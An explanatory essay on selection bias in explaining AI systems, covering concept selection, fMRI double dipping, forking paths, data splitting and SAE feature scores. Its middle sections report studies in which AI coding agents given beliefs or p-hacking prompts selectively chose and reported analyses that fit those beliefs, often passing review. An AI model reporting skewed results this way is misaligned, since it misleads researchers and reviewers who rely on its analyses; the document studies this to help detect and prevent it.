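This worst case can occur. Suppose the true value of "down" is 0.8 in one state and 0.6 in another, and the estimate is 0.7 for both. If every other action has the same value in both states, and the estimates reflect this, the estimated Q-distance between the states is 0, but the true distance is 0.2, which is 2δ for δ = 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the performance guarantee limits the agent's loss to 0 when calculated from the estimated distance, but to 20,000 × 0.2 = 4,000 when calculated from the true distance.

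Raman and colleagues' guarantee allows for 4δ because their proof uses the 2δ bound twice, once in case the chosen set's error looks too small and once in case the best set's error looks too large.

Choosing the set with the lowest estimated error makes it more likely that the chosen set's error is underestimated. The estimate is ε̂ = ε + u, where ε is the true error and u is between −2δ and 2δ. A selector that minimizes ε̂ favors sets with a small ε, but also sets with a negative u. Among many sets with the same true error, it picks the one with the most negative u. Estimating that set's error again with a second Q-network, trained in the same way on separate data, would give a higher figure on average.

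ε̂ can also be too high. Since ε is the largest of many distances, noise in the Q-values tends to push its estimate up for any set fixed in advance. Minimizing over sets pushes the estimate down, and which effect is larger depends on the problem. The 2δ bound holds either way, but it is hard to use because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, which nobody knows in a game like Pong.

Raman and colleagues trained their Q-network with Double DQN, which uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value. This counteracts the winner's curse in choosing actions, but not the one in choosing sets of concepts.

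### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about the same problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels. In many studies, researchers correlated each voxel's activity with volunteers' scores on a personality or emotion scale. They then picked the voxels with high correlations and reported how strong those correlations were. The voxels correspond to candidate concepts and the score to the return.

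In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) questioned correlations that seemed too high. Brain scans and personality scales are both noisy, and noise limits how strongly two measurements can correlate. Vul and colleagues estimated that limit at about 0.74, even if the underlying traits were perfectly correlated, but studies had reported correlations such as 0.88 and 0.96. They contacted the researchers behind 55 articles to ask how they had computed their results. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had chosen voxels for their correlation with the score and then reported the correlation from the same data.

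Vul and colleagues showed how easily this procedure can go wrong by simulating studies with 10 volunteers and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. The average activity of the selected voxels correlated very highly with the volunteers' scores, which were also random, and the scatterplots looked convincing. Vul and colleagues also compared temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept only the stocks that matched best and got an average correlation of −0.87.

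Selection can also create false differences between groups. Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain region correlated at 0.88 with men's jealousy ratings and at −0.03 with women's. In a second region, the correlation was 0.88 for women and −0.07 for men. But the researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so random data could have produced the same pattern. Someone could make a similar mistake with AI systems by choosing concepts that correlate with one agent's returns and then reporting that they matter less to another agent.

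In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found double dipping in 57 of them (42%) and could not tell in another 20. They didn't conclude that all of these papers were wrong, since the distortion might be small or might not affect the main claim.

In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used real scans of people who were looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first selected voxels using all the data and only then divided the data into training and test halves, so the test half had already influenced the selection. A simple classifier seemed to identify both the type of object and the type of judgment with over 90% accuracy, but random numbers gave equivalent results. When they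 selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still well above the 50% expected by chance, so that finding was real but exaggerated. Accuracy for the type of judgment fell to chance, which means that finding came entirely from the selection.

Some distortion can remain even when the selected region is truly active and the search includes a correction for the number of voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain with one region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then tested for a difference between A and B in the same data. They found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, four times the nominal rate, because voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their measurements in condition A.

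Selecting cases instead of voxels has similar effects. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* (2019) describes a hypothetical study in which a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons. If researchers group the neurons by initial activity, those that started low appear to become more active, partly because some of the initial readings were low by chance. For the same reason, someone who replays an agent's worst episodes after a small change to the agent should expect an improvement.

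### What the critics disputed

Researchers whose work Vul and colleagues had criticized defended their methods. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step test, which establishes that a correlation exists, and that the reported number merely describes the result. In their *Commentary on Vul et al.*, Nichols and Poline (2009) called the critique overstated. They said that neuroimaging researchers already knew its main points and that it wrongly cast suspicion on sound statistical methods.

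In *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that nobody disputed the inflation. They accepted that a whole-brain search, properly corrected for the number of voxels, can show that a correlation is not zero. But they objected to the reported size of the correlations, which researchers had often treated as meaningful. One paper had claimed that activity in a brain region explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, compared with 16% for a personality questionnaire. The comparison was unfair because only the 74% figure came from choosing and testing on the same data.

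The two sides were partly defending different claims, since a search can provide good evidence that a correlation exists and still badly exaggerate its size. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis that measured the exaggeration directly. In it, Poldrack and Mumford found that a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when they used separate data to select and measure it. The share of variation explained fell from 66% to 31%, a large drop that still leaves a substantial relationship.

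Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Vul and colleagues confirmed that smaller studies in their survey tended to report larger correlations, whether or not they had double dipped. They argued that small samples and double dipping make each other worse.

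A strict threshold makes false alarms rare, but it can inflate the measured correlations of the concepts that pass. Suppose a concept has a true correlation of 0.05, and the selector requires a positive correlation with p below 0.05/200 = 0.00025, a standard correction for testing 200 concepts. With the 400 episodes, the concept passes only when chance pushes its measured correlation well above 0.05. This happens about 0.4% of the time, and the measured correlation then averages about 0.20, four times the true value. With 6,400 episodes, the same concept passes 63% of the time, and its measured correlation when it passes averages about 0.06.

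## Can confidence be overstated when only one analysis was run?

Testing only one concept on the 400 episodes doesn't rule out double dipping. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a single test can be as misleading as a search. Its p-value can't be taken at face value if the researcher would have run a different test on different data.

### Tests that nobody ran

Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. Here y is the data, T is the test result, and φ stands for the choices behind it, such as which cases to leave out or which groups to compare.

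- Simple test, T(y): only one test is possible.
- Pre-chosen test, T(y; φ): several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- Forking paths, T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test but chooses it in light of the data.
- Fishing, T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best result.

Fishing is close to what many people call p-hacking. Gelman and Loken regret both terms because they suggest a deliberate search, so researchers who know they ran only one test conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them. Forking is also harder to correct for than ordinary multiple testing, in which researchers report all their tests, because there is only one test to report and no obvious number to correct for.

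Tests that were never run matter because a p-value depends on the results other datasets would have given. If a concept is unrelated to the return, a test fixed in advance gives p below 0.05 in 5% of the datasets that might have arisen. If the researcher would have switched to a more promising test in some of the other 95%, more than 5% of the datasets would give a "significant" result.

Choosing concepts after seeing the data can lead to overstated confidence when the choice depends on how the concepts relate to the returns. Dropping concepts that hold in almost no episodes, without looking at the returns, doesn't cause this problem. If the remaining concepts are unrelated to the return, each still has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

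Gelman and Loken discuss a study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. In the same journal that year, Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both choices look reasonable, and a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted Beall and Tracy's theory. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical tests.

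### Objections to the argument

Michael Wiebe, an economics student, objected on Gelman's blog, in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices* (2018), that forking paths are just multiple testing under another name. If a researcher could report an effect in men, in women or in both, Wiebe would say the researcher is running many regressions and reporting the significant ones. The two problems are closely related, and choosing one test from a set after seeing the data can't produce more false alarms than running the whole set and reporting any significant result. But a researcher who chooses a test this way may have run only one regression, so even a complete record of the work would contain no discarded results.

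Other researchers may insist that they would have run the same test whatever the data. Gelman and Loken find this implausible if the researchers didn't preregister the analysis, that is, write it down before collecting the data. They add that researchers studying the same topic often make different choices, as in the two fertility studies. These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't prove that a particular team's choices depended on its data.

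Gelman and Loken have more sympathy for a researcher who admits that other data would have led to another paper, and says that papers should report what was found. They agree that papers should do this, but the p-value then loses its usual meaning. They suggest treating the result as exploratory and analyzing all the relevant comparisons together, for instance with a multilevel model, which pulls noisy estimates toward their average. In a 2014 post, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, Gelman noted the awkward contrast with his earlier paper with Hill and Yajima on why researchers usually don't have to worry about multiple comparisons.

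Gelman and Loken also say that forking does little harm when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. They don't think preregistration suits all research, since many of their own best hypotheses came from looking at data. When new data are easy to collect, they recommend following an exploratory study with a preregistered replication. Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this after finding a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception. They estimated that the replication had a better than 99% chance of success, but it failed, with a p-value of 0.59.

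### Where concept selection forks

An explanation of an AI system involves at least seven choices that could have gone differently:

- The concept bank: someone explaining a Pong agent could use the 228 concepts of Raman and colleagues or ask a language model for a new list.
- Thresholds: "the paddle is high" could mean "Paddle Y > 0" or "Paddle Y > 0.1".
- The number of concepts: Raman and colleagues tried both 80 and 112 for bird photographs.
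- The layer: an SAE trained on one layer of a network finds different features from an SAE trained on another.
- The annotation prompt: a language model that labels answers as honest or dishonest needs a definition of honesty.
- The wording of a feature's label: a feature that responds to "matrix", "rows" and "theta" could be called "symbolic mathematics" or "linear algebra", and the two labels predict activity on different texts.
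- The score: a selector can rank concepts by correlation with the return, by Q-distance or by how much they improve a classifier.

Seven choices with three options each give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible analyses. Many would give nearly the same answer, so there are far fewer than 2,187 independent chances of a false alarm. But each option can look like the obvious one to a researcher who has seen only one dataset.

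A language model can let the data shape its choice of concepts even when it proposes only one list. Suppose a researcher shows it the ten best and ten worst of the 400 episodes and asks for five concepts that explain the difference. The model suggests "the ball is near the top edge" and four others, each with a sensible reason. The researcher tests these five on all 400 episodes and tries nothing else.

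If the ten best episodes had been different, the model would have suggested other concepts, with equally sensible reasons. Suppose it sees the ten best and ten worst of 400 episodes and can choose from 200 independent concepts, none related to the return. It picks the five that differ most between the two groups. These 20 episodes are only 5% of the data, but they weigh heavily in the final test because their returns are the most extreme. If returns follow a normal distribution, a concept's difference between the two groups has a correlation of about 0.52 with its measured correlation with return across all 400 episodes. At least one of the five concepts then has a p-value below 0.05 about 74% of the time, compared with 23% for a list written in advance. On average, 1.2 of the five fall below 0.05, instead of 0.25. A model that is worse at spotting differences would produce fewer of these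 false positives.

If the model receives only a description of the game, its list cannot depend on which 400 episodes the researcher recorded. Each concept then has the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, leaving aside what the model learned about the game in training. But a researcher who dislikes the results can ask the model for another list, which will probably be different.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six language models to analyze records of government appointments, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). Results differed between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero. The estimated trend varied in size and sign, mostly because the models handled missing values, sorting and similar details differently. Most runs still found no significant trend, as a human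 analyst had, but a few would have supported the opposite conclusion.

This kind of variation means that the conclusion from a single run depends partly on luck. It also gives anyone who wants a particular answer more results to choose from, but it doesn't bias a run that a researcher commits to in advance.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced such differences to individual analytical choices. They had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data, without giving them any belief to defend. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. That choice accounted for 95% of the variation between agents. In another test, agents measured how strongly successive price changes correlate. The median trend was +1.6% a year for agents that ignored the sign of the correlation and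 −0.6% for agents that kept it. A selector that ranks concepts by correlation also has to either ignore the sign or keep it.

The choice of AI model also affected the choice of analysis. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used correlations between successive price changes, but all the agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used a different measure. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Reading the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation.

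### Agents with opposed beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and opposite beliefs about each of four questions on which researchers disagree. The questions were how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

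Each agent was a copy of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt contained a short paragraph stating its belief, then an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. Nobody told it to aim for a particular result. In each of ten rounds, the agent fitted ten statistical models and could use what it had learned in earlier rounds. It then picked one of its 100 models to report. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports.

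On all four questions, the agents' reports leaned toward their assigned beliefs. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, and agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find the opposite. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020. Among 42 human research teams that had analyzed the same data, the corresponding gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. The gap in z-scores was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

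Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained, 40% of the original, and it must have come from the agents' choices among chance patterns. Shuffling rewards between episodes would be a similar control for concept selection.

In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. In one case, two agents saw almost the same negative estimates, and each responded as a careful analyst might. The anti-immigration agent took the estimates as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and decided to adjust for them.

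By Gelman and Loken's definitions, the final step is closer to fishing than to forking paths, because each agent ran 100 analyses and reported one. The earlier rounds, in which results determined what the agent tried next, resemble forking paths more closely.

Reviewers had trouble spotting problems. A different AI system, Codex with GPT-5.4, read a summary of each analysis and looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the gaps above include only those reports. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposed beliefs. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of the reports, three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). But the human reviewers often disagreed and also read only summaries. Their verdicts are good evidence that readers of a typical publication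 would miss the bias, but weaker evidence that the analyses were sound.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often other data would give such an extreme result. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often other analyses would. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, then

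m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

To estimate it, Miao and colleagues had agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions analyze the immigration data, and recorded every model they fitted. After review, 4,392 analyses remained. If 44 of them gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the share would be 1% and the m-value 0.02. Building this collection cost about $100.

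Of the 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were random draws from the agents' collection. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents use different methods, since about 20% of the human analyses used model types that never appeared in the agents' collection.

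The m-value depends on which analyses are in the collection and how often each kind occurs. These depend on the AI model, the prompts, the assigned beliefs, the number of rounds and the standard of review. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with Codex, the ranking of the human analyses hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93). But different AI systems may overlook the same options. In Gao and Xiao's study, all 150 agents estimated trends with the same kind of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams chose.

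A high m-value means that a result is typical, not that it is true. If every analysis in the collection used only CoinRun's training levels, the claim that the agent seeks the coin would look typical even if it were false. Likewise, a result could have a low m-value because the team behind it was the only one to avoid a common mistake.

### When a stated belief changes little

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from the same immigration survey, based on 20 runs each of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5. When a prompt told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from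 3 to 4 for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance.

An explicit instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code, which then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates had barely changed. Codex supported it in only 5. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code rarely relaxed its criteria, but 12 of its 20 plans never stated what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in favor of the hypothesis. An explanation of an AI system can go wrong in the same way if it correctly reports a correlation between a concept and a behavior, then concludes that the concept "drives" the behavior.

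Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar pattern in nearly 5,000 runs with four language models and three datasets. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, and the results still varied widely. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But the share of runs that supported it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged p-hacking than when it called the hypothesis implausible. An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts rejected more than half of the runs whose prompts told the agent to seek confirmation. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed this gap but did not eliminate it.

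Differences in design may explain why Miao and colleagues found a larger effect of belief than Alizadeh and colleagues did. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, required 100 models from each agent and looked mainly at the one it reported. Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with a neutral prompt and averaged over all the estimates in a run. Since the gap in Miao and colleagues' experiment was close to zero in the first round, a belief may matter mostly when an agent searches for a long time and then has to choose one model. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the concern applies mainly to systems that select iteratively, such as that of Butler and colleagues.

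### Looking for agreement

An agent may also favor its first idea without being told to believe anything. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that obey a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they obey the rule too. If the rule is "increasing numbers", a player who guesses "even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told "yes" and won't discover the mistake. Trying 3, 5, 7, which doesn't fit the guess, would expose it.

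Most of the eleven language models mainly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B made about 14 proposals that contradicted its guess for every 100 that agreed with it, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 66 per 100 and found the rule in 73%. Among models that reason before answering, prompts that encouraged them to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Jhaveri and colleagues note that trying numbers that fit a guess isn't always a bias, because it can expose the error when the true rule is narrower than the guess, but most rules in their game were broad.

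An AI choosing concepts might guess that an agent reacts to "the ball is moving left" and then examine only states where the ball is moving left. It would miss that the agent does the same thing when the ball moves right.

### Unstable labels and scores

When the list of concepts is fixed, someone still has to decide where each one applies, and researchers increasingly leave this to language models. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from social science with 18 language models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those that human labels supported. The analyses missed real differences more often than they found false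 ones.

Someone free to choose among these models and a handful of prompts could find a "significant" difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Yet the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in how often honest researchers would go wrong. Both findings can hold because no style of prompt is reliably safer, but having several prompts makes it easier to pick a convenient result. Fixing the prompt in advance and running it on a model released later would remove much of this freedom. Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels alone kept false alarms to around 10%, which was better than mixing human and machine labels without a correction.

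These experiments all concern data analysis, text labeling or reasoning in general, so applying them to concept selection is an extrapolation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies forks in interpretability itself, using the scores that language models give to descriptions of SAE features. The simulation score compares a feature's predicted activity with its actual activity. Detection measures whether a model can use the description to pick out texts that activate the feature, and fuzzing does the same for marked words within a text. Purity measures whether strong activation is limited to the described concept.

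Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how consistently each score distinguished between features. A reliability of 1 means that the differences between features stayed the same, and a value near 0 means that they were mostly noise. For the small language model Pythia-160M, the results were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
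|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random sample from the same collection | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description without changing its meaning made little difference to simulation and detection scores. The random sample of texts mattered far more, accounting for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, compared with less than 7% for the design of the SAE. Low reliability across collections of texts may partly reflect real differences, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but this can't explain differences between random samples from the same collection.

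Average scores remained fairly stable, so reporting only averages hides how much the top-ranked features changed between samples. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Van der Ben and colleagues found the same in the larger model Apertus-8B. A selector that keeps the features with the best descriptions and then filters them by reward would therefore start from a largely random shortlist.

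## How far does testing on fresh data solve the problem?

Suppose a selector searches 200 of the 400 episodes, and a researcher tests its choices on the other 200. Luck in the first 200 may still determine which concepts the selector picks, but it can't make them look good in episodes that played no part in the choice. This method, called data splitting, prevents double dipping and removes the effect of forking paths, however many analyses the selector ran.

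The method works for any selector. Call the two parts of the data D₁ and D₂, and let c be the concept the selector picks after analyzing D₁. If the episodes are independent of one another, D₂ has the same distribution whatever c turns out to be. So if c is unrelated to the return,

Pr(p-value in D₂ < 0.05, given that the selector picked c) = 0.05

This holds whether the selector is a simple ranking by correlation or a language model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. It fails if information about D₂ reaches the selector. A language model may already have such information from its training, and splitting the data cannot remove it.

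### A procedure for concepts

1. Set the test episodes aside at random, before any person or AI has looked at them, and store them where the selector has no access.
2. Let the selector work on the remaining episodes for as many rounds as it needs.
3. Write down the final list of concepts, with the exact wording of each, the code or prompt that measures it, the expected direction of its correlation with the return, and the statistical test. Save a dated copy.
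4. Measure the concepts in the test episodes without access to the returns.
5. Run the test once for every concept on the list, and report all the results.

The measuring code matters as much as the wording, because it sets the cutoff for a concept such as "the ball is near the top edge". A researcher who gets a p-value of 0.09 with one cutoff and then tries another is using the test episodes to choose the concept. If a language model does the measuring, the saved copy should also include the model's exact version.

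A researcher could find a concept with an SAE, then use a different tool, such as a language model or a simple classifier, to identify it in the test data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are good at discovering concepts nobody had in mind, but they review large evaluations in which simpler methods, such as logistic regression, detected known concepts at least as well as SAEs did.

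### Splitting by episode

The test set has to consist of whole episodes. Suppose each episode has 1,000 states, and a researcher randomly splits them into two halves, so that each half contains about 500 states from every episode. For any given episode, the fraction of time a concept holds will be nearly the same in both halves, and the return will be identical. If the strongest of 200 unrelated concepts has a 0.15 correlation with return by chance in one half, its correlation will be about the same in the other. The test will then seem to confirm a correlation that arose by chance.

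With language models, too, several answers to one prompt, or several turns of one conversation, belong in the same part of the data. How far the result generalizes also depends on the unit used to split the data. New episodes from one trained agent can support a claim about that agent, but a general claim about agents trained this way requires testing other agents.

### The cost in statistical power

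Power is the probability that a test detects a real relationship. For a true correlation of 0.2, a test at the 5% level has a power of about 98% with 400 episodes and 81% with 200. If the selector picks ten concepts, a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, so each concept needs a p-value below 0.005. Power with 200 episodes then falls to about 51%.

The selector also has to find the concept first. Suppose one of the 200 concepts has a true correlation of 0.2 with the return, the other 199 are unrelated to it, and the selector picks the ten with the strongest correlations:

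| Episodes for choosing | Episodes for testing | Chance the real concept is in the top ten | Chance it passes the test if chosen | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 51% | 75% | 38% |
| 200 | 200 | 81% | 51% | 41% |
| 300 | 100 | 93% | 21% | 20% |

Even the best of these splits misses the real concept more than half the time. Testing all 200 concepts on all 400 episodes, with a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, would detect it 65% of the time. But the correction requires a complete list of candidates, which doesn't exist if a language model invents concepts after reading the episodes.

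Recording more games from a game-playing agent often costs little. If the selector uses all 400 episodes and the researcher records 400 new ones for the test, the chance of finding and confirming the concept rises to about 87%. Brain scans and human ratings cost far more, so researchers who use them often have to split their existing data between selection and testing.

Reporting only the concepts that pass would bring back the winner's curse. With 200 test episodes and a significance threshold of 0.005, a concept with a true correlation of 0.2 has an average measured correlation of about 0.25 when it passes. If the researcher reports the results for all ten concepts, the test estimates are not inflated on average.

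### When the measure itself comes from the data

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) studies experiments in which researchers don't know in advance what they will measure. It calls the rule that turns a text into a measurement the "codebook function", or g. For a politician's biography, g might record whether the politician is a lawyer. Researchers rarely have a complete g before they start reading, and usually refine it as they go.

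This can lead to overfitting, since a researcher who tries many versions of g may mistake noise for an effect. Egami and colleagues also identify a separate problem. Experiments normally rest on the assumption that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment:

Yᵢ(T) = Yᵢ(Tᵢ)

Here T lists the treatments of all units, and Tᵢ is the treatment of unit i. A measure discovered from the same data can violate this assumption.

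Suppose a developer randomly assigns 400 users to two versions of a chatbot, and a language model reads all the conversations and proposes categories for comparing them. If one user had received the other version, their conversation would have been different, and the model might have proposed "gives warnings" instead of "sounds unsure". The measured outcomes of the other 399 users would then have changed, even though their conversations stayed the same. Egami and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, nobody can work out how biased or variable the estimated effect is. Hiding from the model which user had which version doesn't help, because the model still reads the conversations, which are the outcomes and depend on the version.

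Splitting the data solves both problems. Once the researcher has fixed g using one part, each user's outcome in the other part depends only on that user's treatment. But the result applies to that particular g. Egami and colleagues stress that there is no single correct g, and a different random split might have led to different categories, and so to a different question.

Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, developed a version for language models, which has three parts:

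- Is there any difference? A model learns to predict which of two groups a text comes from, and the researchers measure its accuracy on held-out texts. They compare this with its accuracy after shuffling the group labels, which shows how well it would do by luck.
- What is the difference? A language model reads the training texts with their group labels and proposes themes, each with a scale for scoring it. A person then scores the held-out texts on these scales before receiving the labels.
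- How complete is the description? The researchers compare how well the theme scores alone predict the group with how well an unrestricted model does. A completeness near 1 means that the themes capture most of the difference that anyone could find.

Modarressi and colleagues use human scorers because they don't think anyone can guarantee that an AI will score the themes correctly. They also recommend publicly archiving the proposed themes, not just the algorithm, before opening the next part of the data, because running the algorithm again might produce different themes.

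The team tried the method on two groups of academic abstracts. Google's Gemini proposed themes, and a team member scored them. The themes captured almost all of the difference between the groups. But this was an easy test, because the groups were existing categories of papers, which probably differ in obvious ways.

### Concepts that passed on held-out text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual method for finding SAE features that predict an outcome. Only the method's selection step uses the outcome.

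The selection applies to a feature Z, but the reader receives a description in words, Ẑ. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

where δ measures how badly the description fits. To compute it, take the share of texts with the described property in which the feature is active, and the share of texts with an active feature that have the property. Subtract the smaller of these from 1, then divide by the share of texts without the feature or the share without the property, whichever is smaller.

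Suppose a feature separates outcomes by 0.20, and both the feature and the described property are absent from 90% of texts. If both measures of fit are 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the description separates outcomes by at least 0.09. If both are 0.8, δ is about 0.22, which exceeds 0.20, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the description separates outcomes at all. Testing the description directly on new texts is therefore safer.

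*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* tested hypotheses on held-out texts from three datasets: headlines and their click rates, restaurant reviews and their star ratings, and speeches in Congress and the speaker's party. The headline data had 8,800 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 held out. For each dataset, the method generated 20 hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts each one applied to, and a single regression tested all 20 at a significance threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods.

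This is strong evidence that most of the associations were real. The 15 that failed weren't necessarily false, since the regression also penalizes hypotheses that overlap with others. But with thousands of texts, even a tiny association can be statistically significant. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no significant headline hypothesis scored above 0.58 on its own, and all 20 together scored 0.69.

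A concept can also pass a test on fresh data without explaining anything. One competing method predicted restaurant ratings slightly better overall, partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. Similarly, for a Pong agent, "the agent is ahead" would correlate with the return however many fresh episodes were tested.

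Fresh data from the same source will also confirm a misleading association. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* gives an example from Taddy. National parks are not an inherently partisan topic, but language about them predicts a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across states. New speeches by politicians from the same states would show the same pattern.

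### What people prefer in chatbot answers

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to seven datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers train language models on such choices, so the choices are part of the objective. For each dataset, an SAE learned 32 features from the differences between the two answers, without access to people's choices. GPT-5 described the features, and another model used each description to annotate 300 held-out pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if these annotations correlated significantly with its activity. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

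These held-out pairs test whether the words fit the feature. To study whether the feature predicts people's choices, Movva and colleagues used regressions that control for the length of the answers. From each of five datasets, they took the ten features most strongly linked to the choices, and 47 of these 50 were significant when considered together. Luck in picking the top ten can't explain this, because if none of the 160 features in the five datasets were related to people's choices, only about eight would be expected to be significant at the 5% level.

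Interpreting an association is harder than detecting it. In one dataset, people chose answers that emphasized environmental sustainability 34 percentage points less often. Most of these people were politically center or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues think they probably rejected the answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalize the topic where it is relevant, and a held-out set with the same kinds of prompts wouldn't reveal the error.

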